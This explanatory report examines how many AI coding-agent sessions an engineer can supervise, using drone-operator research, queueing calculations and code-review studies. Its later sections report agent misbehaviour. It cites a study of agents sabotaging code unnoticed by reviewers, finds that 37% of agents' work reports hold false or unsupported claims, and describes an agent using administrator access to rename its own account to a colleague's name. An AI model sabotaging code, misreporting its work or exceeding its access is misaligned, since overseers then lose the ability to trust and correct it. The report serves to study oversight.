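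At first, each operator checked the health of five drones by hand. The screen showed one drone at a time, and the operator compared 13 readings with a paper checklist whose acceptable values changed with the stage of the flight. Checking one drone took 5 minutes, so a full round of five took about 25. Finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. The operators found the work exhausting within an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth drone.

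The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. The time needed per drone fell from 5 minutes to 2, and operators detected most faults within about 5 seconds. Neither figure got worse when the number of drones doubled to ten. The next display grouped the readings into four categories, including engine and communication, and the researchers gradually added drones until each operator had 20. They concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 efficiently.

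The same small group tried each new display after using the older ones, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice is unlikely to explain all of it, since these operators already had years of experience. The new display also helped with only part of the job. Finding the source of a fault took as long with the marked readings as with the paper checklist, because an operator who knows that a drone has a problem still has to work out what caused it.

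Porat and colleagues found that experienced operators who also had to manage the mission and the sensors could control at most three drones, not 15. For numbers above three, they compared a single operator with a team controlling the same number of drones. Teams generally did better, except when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped. In those cases, the drawbacks of coordinating with colleagues outweighed the benefits.

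Differences between operators are not needed to explain why published limits run from one vehicle to over a hundred. Skilled operators struggled with five drones, supervised 15 with a different display, and could manage only three when the job included deciding what the drones should do. Operators do differ from one another, but most of these experiments report averages that hide how much.

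## What has been measured on engineers running several sessions

Researchers studying unmanned vehicles looked for limits by giving operators more vehicles until performance fell. In the closest study of engineers, by Long and colleagues, participants chose how many sessions to run, first in their own work and then in an experiment. Other evidence comes from usage logs, which record how long agents run but not how much attention they need, and from engineers' accounts of their own limits.

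### How many sessions experienced users run

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers in June 2026. Most usually ran two to four sessions at once, and 8 usually ran three. The most each developer had run at once ranged from three to eight, with five people naming five and one naming eight. One developer also described a cloud setup for handing out small, isolated issues to 20 sessions.

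Even these users often ran only one session. On average, they estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several sessions running, 49% with one and 6% without AI.

Eleven of the 14 engineers also divided tasks so that agents would not touch each other's output. One had found that reconciling overlapping work in the same repository took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Three sessions is therefore a typical number for mostly independent tasks, and engineers whose tasks overlap should expect fewer.

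The interviews can't show that three is the best number, because nobody measured what the developers produced with two sessions or with five. Long and colleagues also invited only people with extensive experience running more than two sessions, which left out anyone who had tried it and gone back to one. Half of the 14 were doctoral students on research internships, and their code may not need the same checking as code a company has to maintain for years.

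### An experiment with a supervision tool

In August 2026, Long and colleagues had 16 developers from inside the company work on a small dating app and a small shopping app. Each app came with six tickets, written descriptions of changes to make. Two required changes to the same file, two depended on each other, and two were independent. One ticket in each set also required a decision about how the product should behave.

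Participants had 20 minutes for each of the two applications and used ParallelPilot, the researchers' supervision tool, for one of them. Which application they used it for, and whether they used it first or second, varied between participants. ParallelPilot identifies which tickets can run in parallel, logs each agent's work, and has a dashboard that flags when an agent has finished, stalled, hit an error or asked a question. Without it, participants could still open several GitHub Copilot sessions, create worktrees and take notes.

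| Average per person | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most sessions running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
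| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Finished tickets per minute rose by 63%, while the peak number of sessions rose by 41%. The extra session is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although the peak doesn't show how many sessions people ran on average.

Better planning may explain more of the gain in speed than better monitoring does. Participants whose ratings for planning and coordination improved most with the tool also tended to gain most in tickets per minute (a correlation of 0.62). Long and colleagues found no significant link between better monitoring and faster work. They call this analysis exploratory, and with only 16 participants it is weak evidence about which part of the tool helped.

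Participants' ratings for noticing that an agent needed them rose by 2.6 points, but their ratings for knowing what each agent was doing rose by only about 1 point, which just missed significance after a correction for the number of comparisons. Their sense of control did not change significantly. These results fit the earlier distinction between perceiving that something has happened and understanding it. They also resemble the results of Porat and colleagues, whose new display helped drone operators detect faults within seconds but did not help them find the cause any sooner.

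Some participants thought the tool had somewhat reduced their understanding of the work. One described using it as "giving up my internal representation" of the work. Another said that seeing the plan made them keep moving forward and inspect less. When asked which condition made the agents' output easier to verify, 9 saw no difference, 4 chose ParallelPilot and 3 chose working without it. A sample this small could miss a modest improvement in control, but these results give no reason to assume there was one.

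### What the experiment leaves out

The most important omission is that participants did not have to review the agents' changes. They also did not have to manage pull requests or merge anything. The researchers compared screen recordings with the code to confirm that finished tickets corresponded to real changes, but they did not assess the code's long-term quality. At 0.445 tickets a minute, a ticket is finished every 2.2 minutes, and an engineer who had to review each one carefully might well fall behind.

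Some of the increase in sessions may also come from ParallelPilot's default plan, which uses three agents, rather than from greater capacity. People who had the tool peaked at 3.25 sessions on average. They could change the plan, but 15 of the 16 participants rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at parallel coding, so they had little basis for preferring another number.

People also received extra instruction before using the tool: a five-minute video on supervision practices and a short trial setup. Part of the gain could come from the video. But six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, which would have made the two conditions more alike and the measured gain smaller.

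The twenty-minute blocks were too short for some of the difficulties of real work to appear. No participant had to return to a session after a two-hour meeting or remember why an agent had chosen a database two days earlier. Long and colleagues acknowledge that blocks this short may understate how hard it is to recover context. All participants also worked for the same company and used the same coding assistant.

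The main result stands despite these limits, because the same people finished more work with the tool than without it. But the researchers never assigned anyone a particular number of sessions, so the experiment can't show when adding another session stops helping. Crandall and Cummings did set the team size in their maze experiment, so they could conclude that the best size was between four and six.

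### How long agents run between prompts

The examples so far have assumed 20-minute turns, where a turn is everything an agent does between receiving a prompt and stopping. Usage data show that an ordinary turn is much shorter.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from 3.2 million users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, and nine in ten ended within about six and a half minutes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found a similar median for Claude Code turns, around 45 seconds, which changed little over several months.

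The longest turns in Claude Code did become longer. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suggests that it came partly from experienced users trusting the agent with more, and not only from better models. These figures predate much of 2026's progress in models, but the newer Copilot figures show that ordinary turns were still short in June.

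The result of putting such data into the fan-out formula depends heavily on which average an engineer uses. If every reply takes 1 minute, the ceiling is about 2 sessions with the median Copilot turn of 63 seconds and 7.6 with the mean of 396 seconds.

Mean turn length is the right average for estimating the share of attention a session takes up over many turns. But the mean for Copilot is slightly above the 90th percentile, because a few very long turns pull it up. If someone opened seven sessions based on that mean, most of them would stop again after a minute or two, and the person would have spare time only when several agents were on long runs at the same time.

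Long turns aren't always productive, either. Liu and colleagues sorted turns by the kind of work the agent did and found that 9% consisted of long retry loops after failures, with a median of 36 calls to the language model. Builds and terminal commands that stalled also took up much of the time agents spent running tools.

These data are also weak evidence about parallel work, because most of the Copilot users in the sample can't have been running several agents all day. The median user had only two sessions in the week, and nine in ten had no more than eight. Engineers who do run several agents all day may give them longer tasks, so they would do better to measure their own turns than to rely on these figures.

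### How long sessions wait for the user

In the Copilot data, sessions with more than one turn spent a median of 80% of their time between turns, waiting for the user. In the queue calculation with five sessions, each session spent about 36% of its time waiting for a reply or receiving one, so agents in ordinary use evidently wait for people much more than calculated.

While a session is idle, the user may be reading its output, working in another session or eating lunch, and the log records the same gap in each case. The 80% therefore can't all be counted as attention time or as spare capacity.

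Liu and colleagues also give very different medians for these pauses. Their median for user idle time between turns is about 25 minutes, and their graph of it appears to count sessions. When they instead measured individual gaps in which the model or the tools went unused across a turn boundary, the medians were about 3 and 4 minutes. Used as interaction time in the formula, 25 minutes would make a second session look almost pointless and 3 minutes would make it look easy, but neither number measures how long anyone spent on a reply.

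Reading everything an agent writes would take much longer than 3 minutes. Long and colleagues cite an average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute and an Anthropic estimate that a user task produces roughly 3,200 words of output. At that speed, reading the output of one task would take an engineer over 13 minutes, so anyone supervising several sessions has to skim or rely on summaries.

### Why agents stop and why people interrupt them

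Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons for 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. When the agent stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It stopped to collect diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%.

Missing credentials or access accounted for 12% of stops, and requests for approval accounted for 11%. An engineer could prevent many of these by arranging access and permissions beforehand. Choices between approaches are harder to settle in advance, and they require the engineer to remember what the software is for.

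People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. If they watch more, the extra autonomy will free less of their attention than you would expect from the approval figures.

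People supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In both cases they had noticed a problem while the agent was still running. Someone with six sessions open might notice the same problem only after the agent had finished.

At Anthropic, people intervened in a session an average of 5.4 times in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions leave more time for other sessions, provided that each intervention takes no longer than before. The company was studying its own staff using its own product, so other organisations may not see the same change.

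Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reported that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. That average doesn't show how many sessions they ran at once.

### Why METR's time horizon is not neglect time

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5. This means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person that long. The figure does not measure how long the agent runs or how long an engineer can leave it alone.

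The five hours are therefore human working time. If the agent finishes such a task in 30 minutes, its activity time is 30 minutes. With 5 minutes of attention per visit, putting 300 minutes into the fan-out formula would give a ceiling of 61 sessions, while the agent's real running time gives 7. (Five minutes is also very little for judging a result that would have taken a person most of a day.)

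The success rate is a second difference. Neglect time depends on the performance an engineer will accept, and few would accept code that fails half the time.

METR also tests models without a person to consult, on tasks with no real-world consequences. Anthropic points out that in everyday use the agent stops to ask questions and people interrupt it. In the same period, one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Comparing that figure with METR's can't show how far practice falls behind ability, because METR's figure measures task difficulty and the Claude Code figure measures elapsed time.

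A better model may solve harder problems, which lengthens its time horizon, while finishing familiar tasks faster, which shortens its runs. Newer models have longer time horizons than Claude Opus 4.5, but an engineer still has to measure how long they run before needing attention.

### A survey of mental fatigue

One developer Long and colleagues interviewed said that moving between sessions on different features left the brain "fried quickly". *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, examined a similar complaint among 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. It defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity.

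*AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14% of workers who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry". ITPro gives the share as 18% in software engineering and development, 26% in marketing and about 9% in management. Participants described mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

The survey is only loosely related to the number of coding sessions. Axios lists people who use several tools and people who oversee several agents among those most at risk. The productivity comparison in Fortune (2026), however, counts AI tools, and more tools did not always go with higher productivity. An engineer with six Claude Code sessions is using one tool. Another who uses a chat assistant, a meeting transcriber and an image generator is using three and may have no agents to supervise. A point at which additional tools stop helping therefore can't serve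 as a limit on sessions.

This was also a cross-sectional survey, which compared different people at one time. It can show that fatigue is more common among people who oversee a lot of AI work, but not that the oversight caused it. Overworked people may use more AI because they are already tired. The researchers say they saw the problem in people regarded as high performers, and such people may take on more work of every kind.

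The definition makes the cause harder to test because people must judge for themselves whether their fatigue comes from AI. Someone exhausted by deadlines could reasonably blame the agents that were running at the time. A stronger study would follow the same engineers while they ran different numbers of sessions, and record their errors as well as how they felt.

Still, the survey is a reason to consider more than output when judging how many sessions an engineer can supervise. An engineer might finish more tickets with five sessions than with three but be unable to keep that up for a week, which the 20-minute experiment was too short to detect.

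### What practitioners say about their own limits

Engineers' own accounts of how many sessions they can supervise vary widely. Simon Willison and Addy Osmani, who are well known for writing about programming, describe low personal limits. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says he runs ten or more sessions. Cherny knows the tool unusually well and works for the company that sells it, so his number is an example of what one expert user can do and weak evidence of what a typical team can manage.

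Adam Tornhill, founder of the code-analysis company CodeScene, is more concerned about the decisions agents make without the engineer noticing. An agent may choose how to store a date or what to do when a payment fails, then report only that the feature works. An engineer could run ten such sessions smoothly and still not know what the software does. Estimates of how many agents an engineer can supervise will be lower if they count keeping track of these decisions as part of the job, rather than only answering agents' questions.

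Fortune reports that the programming blogger Steve Yegge compares AI to a vampire because it encourages people to overwork. If he is right, engineers may open more sessions than they can sustain because there is always another task to delegate.

None of these accounts includes a measurement of output, and people with unusual working habits are probably more likely to write about how they work. The accounts are useful mainly where they record a change in one person's practice. Duthu, another practitioner, went from two sessions to a dozen within three months. A person's memory and reading speed don't improve sixfold in three months, so the increase must have come mostly from a change in how Duthu worked.

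The fan-out formula shows roughly how large that change would have to be. If the agents always ran for 20 minutes, raising the ceiling from two sessions to twelve would require cutting the attention per visit from 20 minutes to less than 2. If each visit always took 5 minutes, the runs would have to grow from 5 minutes to 55. Delegating larger tasks, answering questions in advance and reading less of the output would all tend to raise the ceiling. Reading less is the only one of these that can do so without better agents or better instructions, but it is also the most likely to let errors through.

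## Counting the time needed to review the code

Somebody has to judge whether to accept each finished change, and that work grows with the number of changes, regardless of how many sessions are open. None of the ceilings so far includes this work, and Long and colleagues left it out of their experiment. An engineer can give a finished agent another task in half a minute without looking at the code, and the fan-out formulas would treat this as an ideal session because it runs for a long time and needs very little attention.

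### Applying Little's law to reviews

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, connects the number of tasks in progress with the rate at which they finish:

average work in progress = completion rate × average time per task

This calculation assumes only that, over a long period, tasks finish as fast as new ones start. Unlike the repairer model, it makes no assumption about how much the times vary.

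Suppose an engineer spends four hours of an eight-hour day on review, and each change takes 30 minutes to review. The engineer can then review eight changes a day, or an average of one an hour. If each change takes 90 minutes from the first prompt to the merge, the engineer can keep an average of 1.5 sessions going (1 change per hour × 1.5 hours per change).

Opening more sessions doesn't get more changes merged. If the engineer keeps five changes in progress, each takes 5 hours from start to merge by Little's law, and the extra 3.5 hours are spent waiting for review. If agents get new tasks while their old changes wait, the backlog of unreviewed changes grows without limit. When five agents together finish 20 changes a day, the backlog grows by 12 a day. After a five-day week, the engineer has 60 changes left to review, which will take seven and a half days.

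When agents run longer, the engineer can have more sessions in progress at once but doesn't merge more changes. If each change took 3.5 hours from start to merge, the engineer could have 3.5 sessions in progress and would still merge 8 changes a day.

Shorter reviews raise both. The 90 minutes in the example include 60 minutes of work before the review and 30 minutes of review, so with a shorter review the code is also merged sooner.

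| Review time per change | Changes a day | Start to merge | Average sessions in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 4 | 120 min | 1.0 |
| 30 min | 8 | 90 min | 1.5 |
| 10 min | 24 | 70 min | 3.5 |

When each review takes 10 minutes, the time spent replying to agents may become the limit instead. If each change needs two 5-minute replies before it is ready, 24 changes need four hours of replies, which fills the other half of the day.

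Many companies also require a colleague to review each change. If every change needs 30 minutes of review from the engineer who ran the agent and another 30 from a colleague, and everyone on the team works this way, engineers who each spend four hours a day reviewing can average four changes a day instead of eight.

### What one company did when its pull requests doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers measured how each developer's monthly pull requests changed after they started using AI tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

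Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI use probably doesn't explain all of this increase. The researchers' preferred estimate, which removes changes that affected the whole company in a given month, is 1.46 times the baseline. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

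If a colleague spent 30 minutes reviewing each pull request, 21.2 pull requests a month would take nearly 11 hours and 44.3 would take 22. The company as a whole had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
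| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers with twice the load are unlikely to have examined every change as closely as before, though a silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skimmed, because someone can read a change carefully and have nothing to say about it.

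The company's merge rate stayed almost flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Pull request authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence against a gradual decline. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review has become more lenient, and none of these measures counts defects that nobody has found or code that will be hard to change next year.

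Human review did not get faster. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received written human comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through this kind of review.

The study did not record how many sessions anyone ran. The company also put no limit on spending for AI tools, so the doubling is closer to a best case than to what most companies should expect. In the example with five agents, unreviewed changes pile up when output outgrows review capacity, but this company merged changes with less human attention.

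### How long reviews take and how many changes get one

The 30 minutes in the example is an assumption. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, while agents write 140 to 200. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Reading 61 lines once takes 1.5 to 3 minutes at the estimated rate, so ten minutes may be enough to review many small changes. A 600-line change takes 15 to 30 minutes just to read, before the engineer has run it or thought about how it affects the rest of the program.

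Code from agents may also take somewhat longer to review than code from people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when AI had written the code. If review time rose in proportion, the engineer's 8 changes a day would fall to about 7.

He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests needed no extra rounds of review but took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than similarly sized ones by the same author in the same month. This elapsed time includes waiting, so it can't be used directly in the calculation.

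Many changes in public repositories get no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no detectable AI involvement. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Pull requests with AI involvement had a lower review rate overall, but this difference disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of the difference.

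The review rate can also be high when people do little of the reviewing. In repositories where both people and agents wrote pull requests, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found a recorded review for 71% of the agent-written ones, slightly more than for the human-written ones. In 58% of those reviewed agent-written pull requests, only agents took part in the review. About a quarter of the human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent. People may have read more code than these figures suggest, since reading leaves no record.

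### Automation bias and complacency

A reviewer who accepts a change as correct based on the agent's summary shows automation bias, like the Patriot operators who trusted their system's recommendations. Complacency is a gradual loss of vigilance, in which the reviewer checks changes less carefully after a long series with nothing wrong in them.

Better agents could make reviewers more complacent. If one change in 20 has a serious fault, an engineer who reviews 8 changes a day gets a faulty one about every two and a half days. If the rate drops to one in 100, the interval grows to two and a half working weeks. There are fewer faults to miss, but the reviewer has less practice at finding them and less reason to expect one.

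Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from fields other than code review.

There is less evidence from code review itself, but it points partly in the same direction. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-generated review to start from. Those who had one focused on the places it pointed to and searched less elsewhere. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) summarize what appears to be the same experiment in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They report that the AI reviews increased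 the number of minor problems people found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time.

Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to notice that the agent had sabotaged the code. Even when a monitoring program explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the sabotaged code. Barely reviewing the code accounted for 67% of the failures, and trust built up through routine use accounted for 11%. The sabotage was designed to escape notice, so the 94% figure is not an estimate of how often reviewers miss ordinary bugs.

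Being told that AI wrote the code does not seem to make reviewers careless. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they reviewed four short Python files written by humans, with some passages falsely labelled as the work of an AI tool. The label made reviewers take longer but did not reduce their scrutiny. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) randomly varied whether a commit message included a statement that the author had used AI, and found that this did not bias the reviews, although the author's seniority did.

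In both experiments, people reviewed only four pieces of code. The results are good evidence against an immediate effect of the label, but complacency would take longer to develop. An engineer reviewing the fortieth change of the week may also be less careful than a volunteer who knows that researchers are watching.

### Models of reviewer fatigue

The calculation with Little's law assumes that the eighth review of the day is as good as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what could happen if it isn't. The simulated reviewer approves or rejects individual agent actions, such as running a command or deploying code. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews. After that, each review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

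With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action let 57% through, because routine requests used up attention the reviewer needed for the dangerous ones. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%.

Turan assumed the rate of decline and says the result follows from that assumption, so these numbers don't describe real reviewers. A real reviewer may take a break, slow down or tire at a different rate, and judging a finished change takes longer than approving a command. The model is useful because it shows the need to measure how the share of faults a person catches changes with the number of reviews they have already done. If that share falls sharply after the fifth change, an engineer with time for 8 reviews a day can do only about 5 good ones.

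### Reducing the amount of code people have to read

One reply is that nobody needs to read every line. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that requiring this would limit agents' output to the speed of human review, and recommends matching the review to the risk. A documentation change might need very little review, while a risky change might need security checks, tests written by a person and a trial release to a few users.

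Tests are the easiest way to reduce how much code an engineer has to read, because a computer can run them on every change. But they only cover what their author thought of. If an agent misunderstands how a discount should work and then writes both the code and its tests, the tests can pass even though the code is wrong.

Automated reviewers have improved quickly. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Within five months, the share of bugs that the best agent named in its first five comments rose from 47.7% to 71.9%. It found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64% of those they had missed. Together, the agent and the human reviewers would have caught 82%.

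The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that a reviewer can't see in the changed lines alone. On two large private repositories, where such bugs were more common, performance was up to 25.5% lower. The test can't include bugs that nobody has found, and it doesn't measure how many of the agents' other comments were false alarms.

Human reviewers were better than the agents at catching code that would be hard to maintain, and *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that more of their comments concerned testing, understanding the code and passing on knowledge. Even if an automated reviewer found every bug, that would not show the engineer what the software now does.

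It is uncertain whether automated reviews save people time. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports that an AI assistant cut the average review time by up to 29%, which would raise the engineer's capacity from 8 changes a day to about 11, but the experiment with 29 developers found no time savings.

In a randomised trial at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers took 5.5% longer when they could see AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised, because they felt obliged to check the fixes too. Hiding the fixes from reviewers by default removed the delay. Automated reviews also take time to read. The best agent in the tests by Yang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 words of review per change, which take about five minutes to read at 238 words a minute.

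Skipping human review altogether saves more time. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some changes into Meta's code without waiting for a person to review them. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident, and only changes with a low enough score continue. Finally, a language model checks whether every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and its confidence score must be at least 8 out of 10. Some fully mechanical changes skip the last two steps because someone has already approved the program that makes them.

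RADAR has landed over 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed were undone at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR picks changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these rates don't show that skipping human review made no difference. They do show that a large company can identify many low-risk changes well enough to keep incidents among them rare. Meta had its own incident records to train the risk model on, and an engineer with a new project doesn't have such records.

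Suppose half of an engineer's changes could safely merge without human review. With four hours of review a day, 16 changes could then merge, or 2 an hour. The unreviewed changes would take 60 minutes from start to merge and the reviewed ones 90, so the average number of sessions in progress would rise from 1.5 to 2.5. But the changes the engineer reviewed would be the harder ones. If each took 45 minutes to review instead of 30, fewer than 11 changes could merge a day, and the average would be only 1.8 sessions.

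## Which findings carry over from vehicles to code and which do not

The vehicle formulas and experiments rest on at least seven assumptions about the machines, the work and the operator that fit coding sessions badly. Some of these assumptions make the vehicle limits too low for an engineer and others make them too high, so no single factor converts a limit on drones into a limit on coding sessions.

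### Late answers usually cost less

A drone that waits too long can miss its target or run out of fuel, whereas a coding session that has stopped to ask a question can usually wait overnight and continue from the same point.

In the queue model, with 20-minute runs and 5-minute replies, going from five sessions to eight adds 2 replies an hour but leaves an average of 2.2 more sessions waiting at any moment. Ignoring switching and review, the extra sessions are worthwhile if the loss from one session waiting an hour is less than the value of about 0.9 of a reply. An idle coding session loses almost nothing, whereas a drone with an hour of fuel left would be lost if it waited that long. This difference raises the number of sessions one engineer can supervise on ordinary coding tasks.

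Some sessions do have deadlines. An agent that stops halfway through converting a live database may leave customers with a broken service, and everyone affected by an outage has to wait for the agent fixing it. An engineer should supervise these sessions more the way an operator supervises drones.

### Failures are harder to see

The fan-out formula uses neglect time, which can be measured only if performance visibly drops at some point. When a robot hits a wall, the display shows that it has stopped, even if the operator overlooks it. A coding agent, however, can go wrong, keep running and then report success.

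*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks and marked when each one went wrong. In half of them, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. The typical run was past recovery by about step 12 but showed no visible sign of trouble until about step 16. In one run, a command to enter the project folder failed silently at step 2. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder, and the first error message came at step 23. An engineer who checked at step 10 would have seen the agent writing pages, with no error message.

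A second model that read the runs as they happened flagged fewer than one failure in ten before recovery became impossible. Such errors are hard to find even after a run ends. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool that located 54–57% of the decisive errors that occurred in the middle of a run, but only 19–26% of those in the first fifth.

The agents in the failed runs used models from 2025 and passed only 19% to 45% of the tasks. Newer agents presumably fail less often, but their failures may not become apparent any sooner.

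The agent's own report is unreliable too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Many of these claims may have been minor, so 37% isn't the share of tasks that failed. In a separate set of cases where users challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user turns, which would take over 20 minutes of attention at 5 minutes a reply.

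A coding session's log records the activity time but not the neglect time, which may have ended long before the agent stopped. An engineer who wants to catch a wrong assumption early has to check on the agent unprompted. Like watching the start of each run, this lowers the maximum number of agents one engineer can supervise.

### Version control undoes only some of the damage

An engineer can undo a coding agent's work by discarding its branch, which isn't possible with a launched missile. If the agent has no access to anything outside that branch, leaving it unattended for an hour usually wastes an hour at worst, so it is safer to leave more sessions alone.

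The protection does not cover an agent's actions on live systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

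Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough to recover from only 35 of the failures. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. An engineer who discards a bad branch and reruns the same prompt could likewise see the same fault recur. A language model classified the failures, and most of the runs were research questions, not coding tasks, so the proportions may differ for code.

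### Mixed tasks, whole days and new models

*Teams* calls fan-out only a guideline for designers, even for the identical, independent robots that the basic formula assumes. An engineer's sessions might include a ten-minute bug fix and a two-hour redesign in the same code. Mixing sessions like these usually lowers the number one engineer can supervise, because the times vary more and their work can conflict.

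A crowded workspace can limit how many machines one person can usefully control, even when that person commands them all together. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), online players used a swarm of simple robots to push an object through a maze. The results suggested a best number of robots, perhaps because of the relative sizes of the robots, the object and the obstacles. Engineers can often choose tasks that don't overlap, which gives them an advantage over drone operators, who must usually take targets as they come.

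Most of the vehicle trials lasted minutes, and the operators had trained for that one task. An engineer has to supervise agents all day, through meetings and other interruptions, and may be responsible for the code for years. Fatigue and forgotten context should lower the number of agents one engineer can supervise. But engineers know their own projects far better than participants knew the mazes, and they can stop starting new agent sessions when they get tired. The trials can't show which effect is larger.

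The vehicle studies also measured a steady stream of events, while coding work comes in bursts. Osmani (2026), in *The future of agentic coding*, notes that someone who delegates whole tasks works hardest when writing the instructions at the start and reviewing the result at the end. If an engineer starts five similar tasks at once, they may well all be ready for review at the same time.

The automation in a vehicle experiment stays the same while researchers take their measurements. When they change it, the number of vehicles one operator can supervise changes too. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes an experiment by Goodrich and colleagues in which neglect hurt a robot's performance less when the robot was more autonomous. Coding agents change every few months, so a limit measured in spring may be wrong by autumn. Better agents generally raise the limit, but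 by the fan-out formula, an agent that only works faster lowers it.

### When an agent directs the other agents

In nearly all the vehicle experiments, a person deals directly with each machine. An engineer can instead talk to an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work, starts other agents and answers some of their questions.

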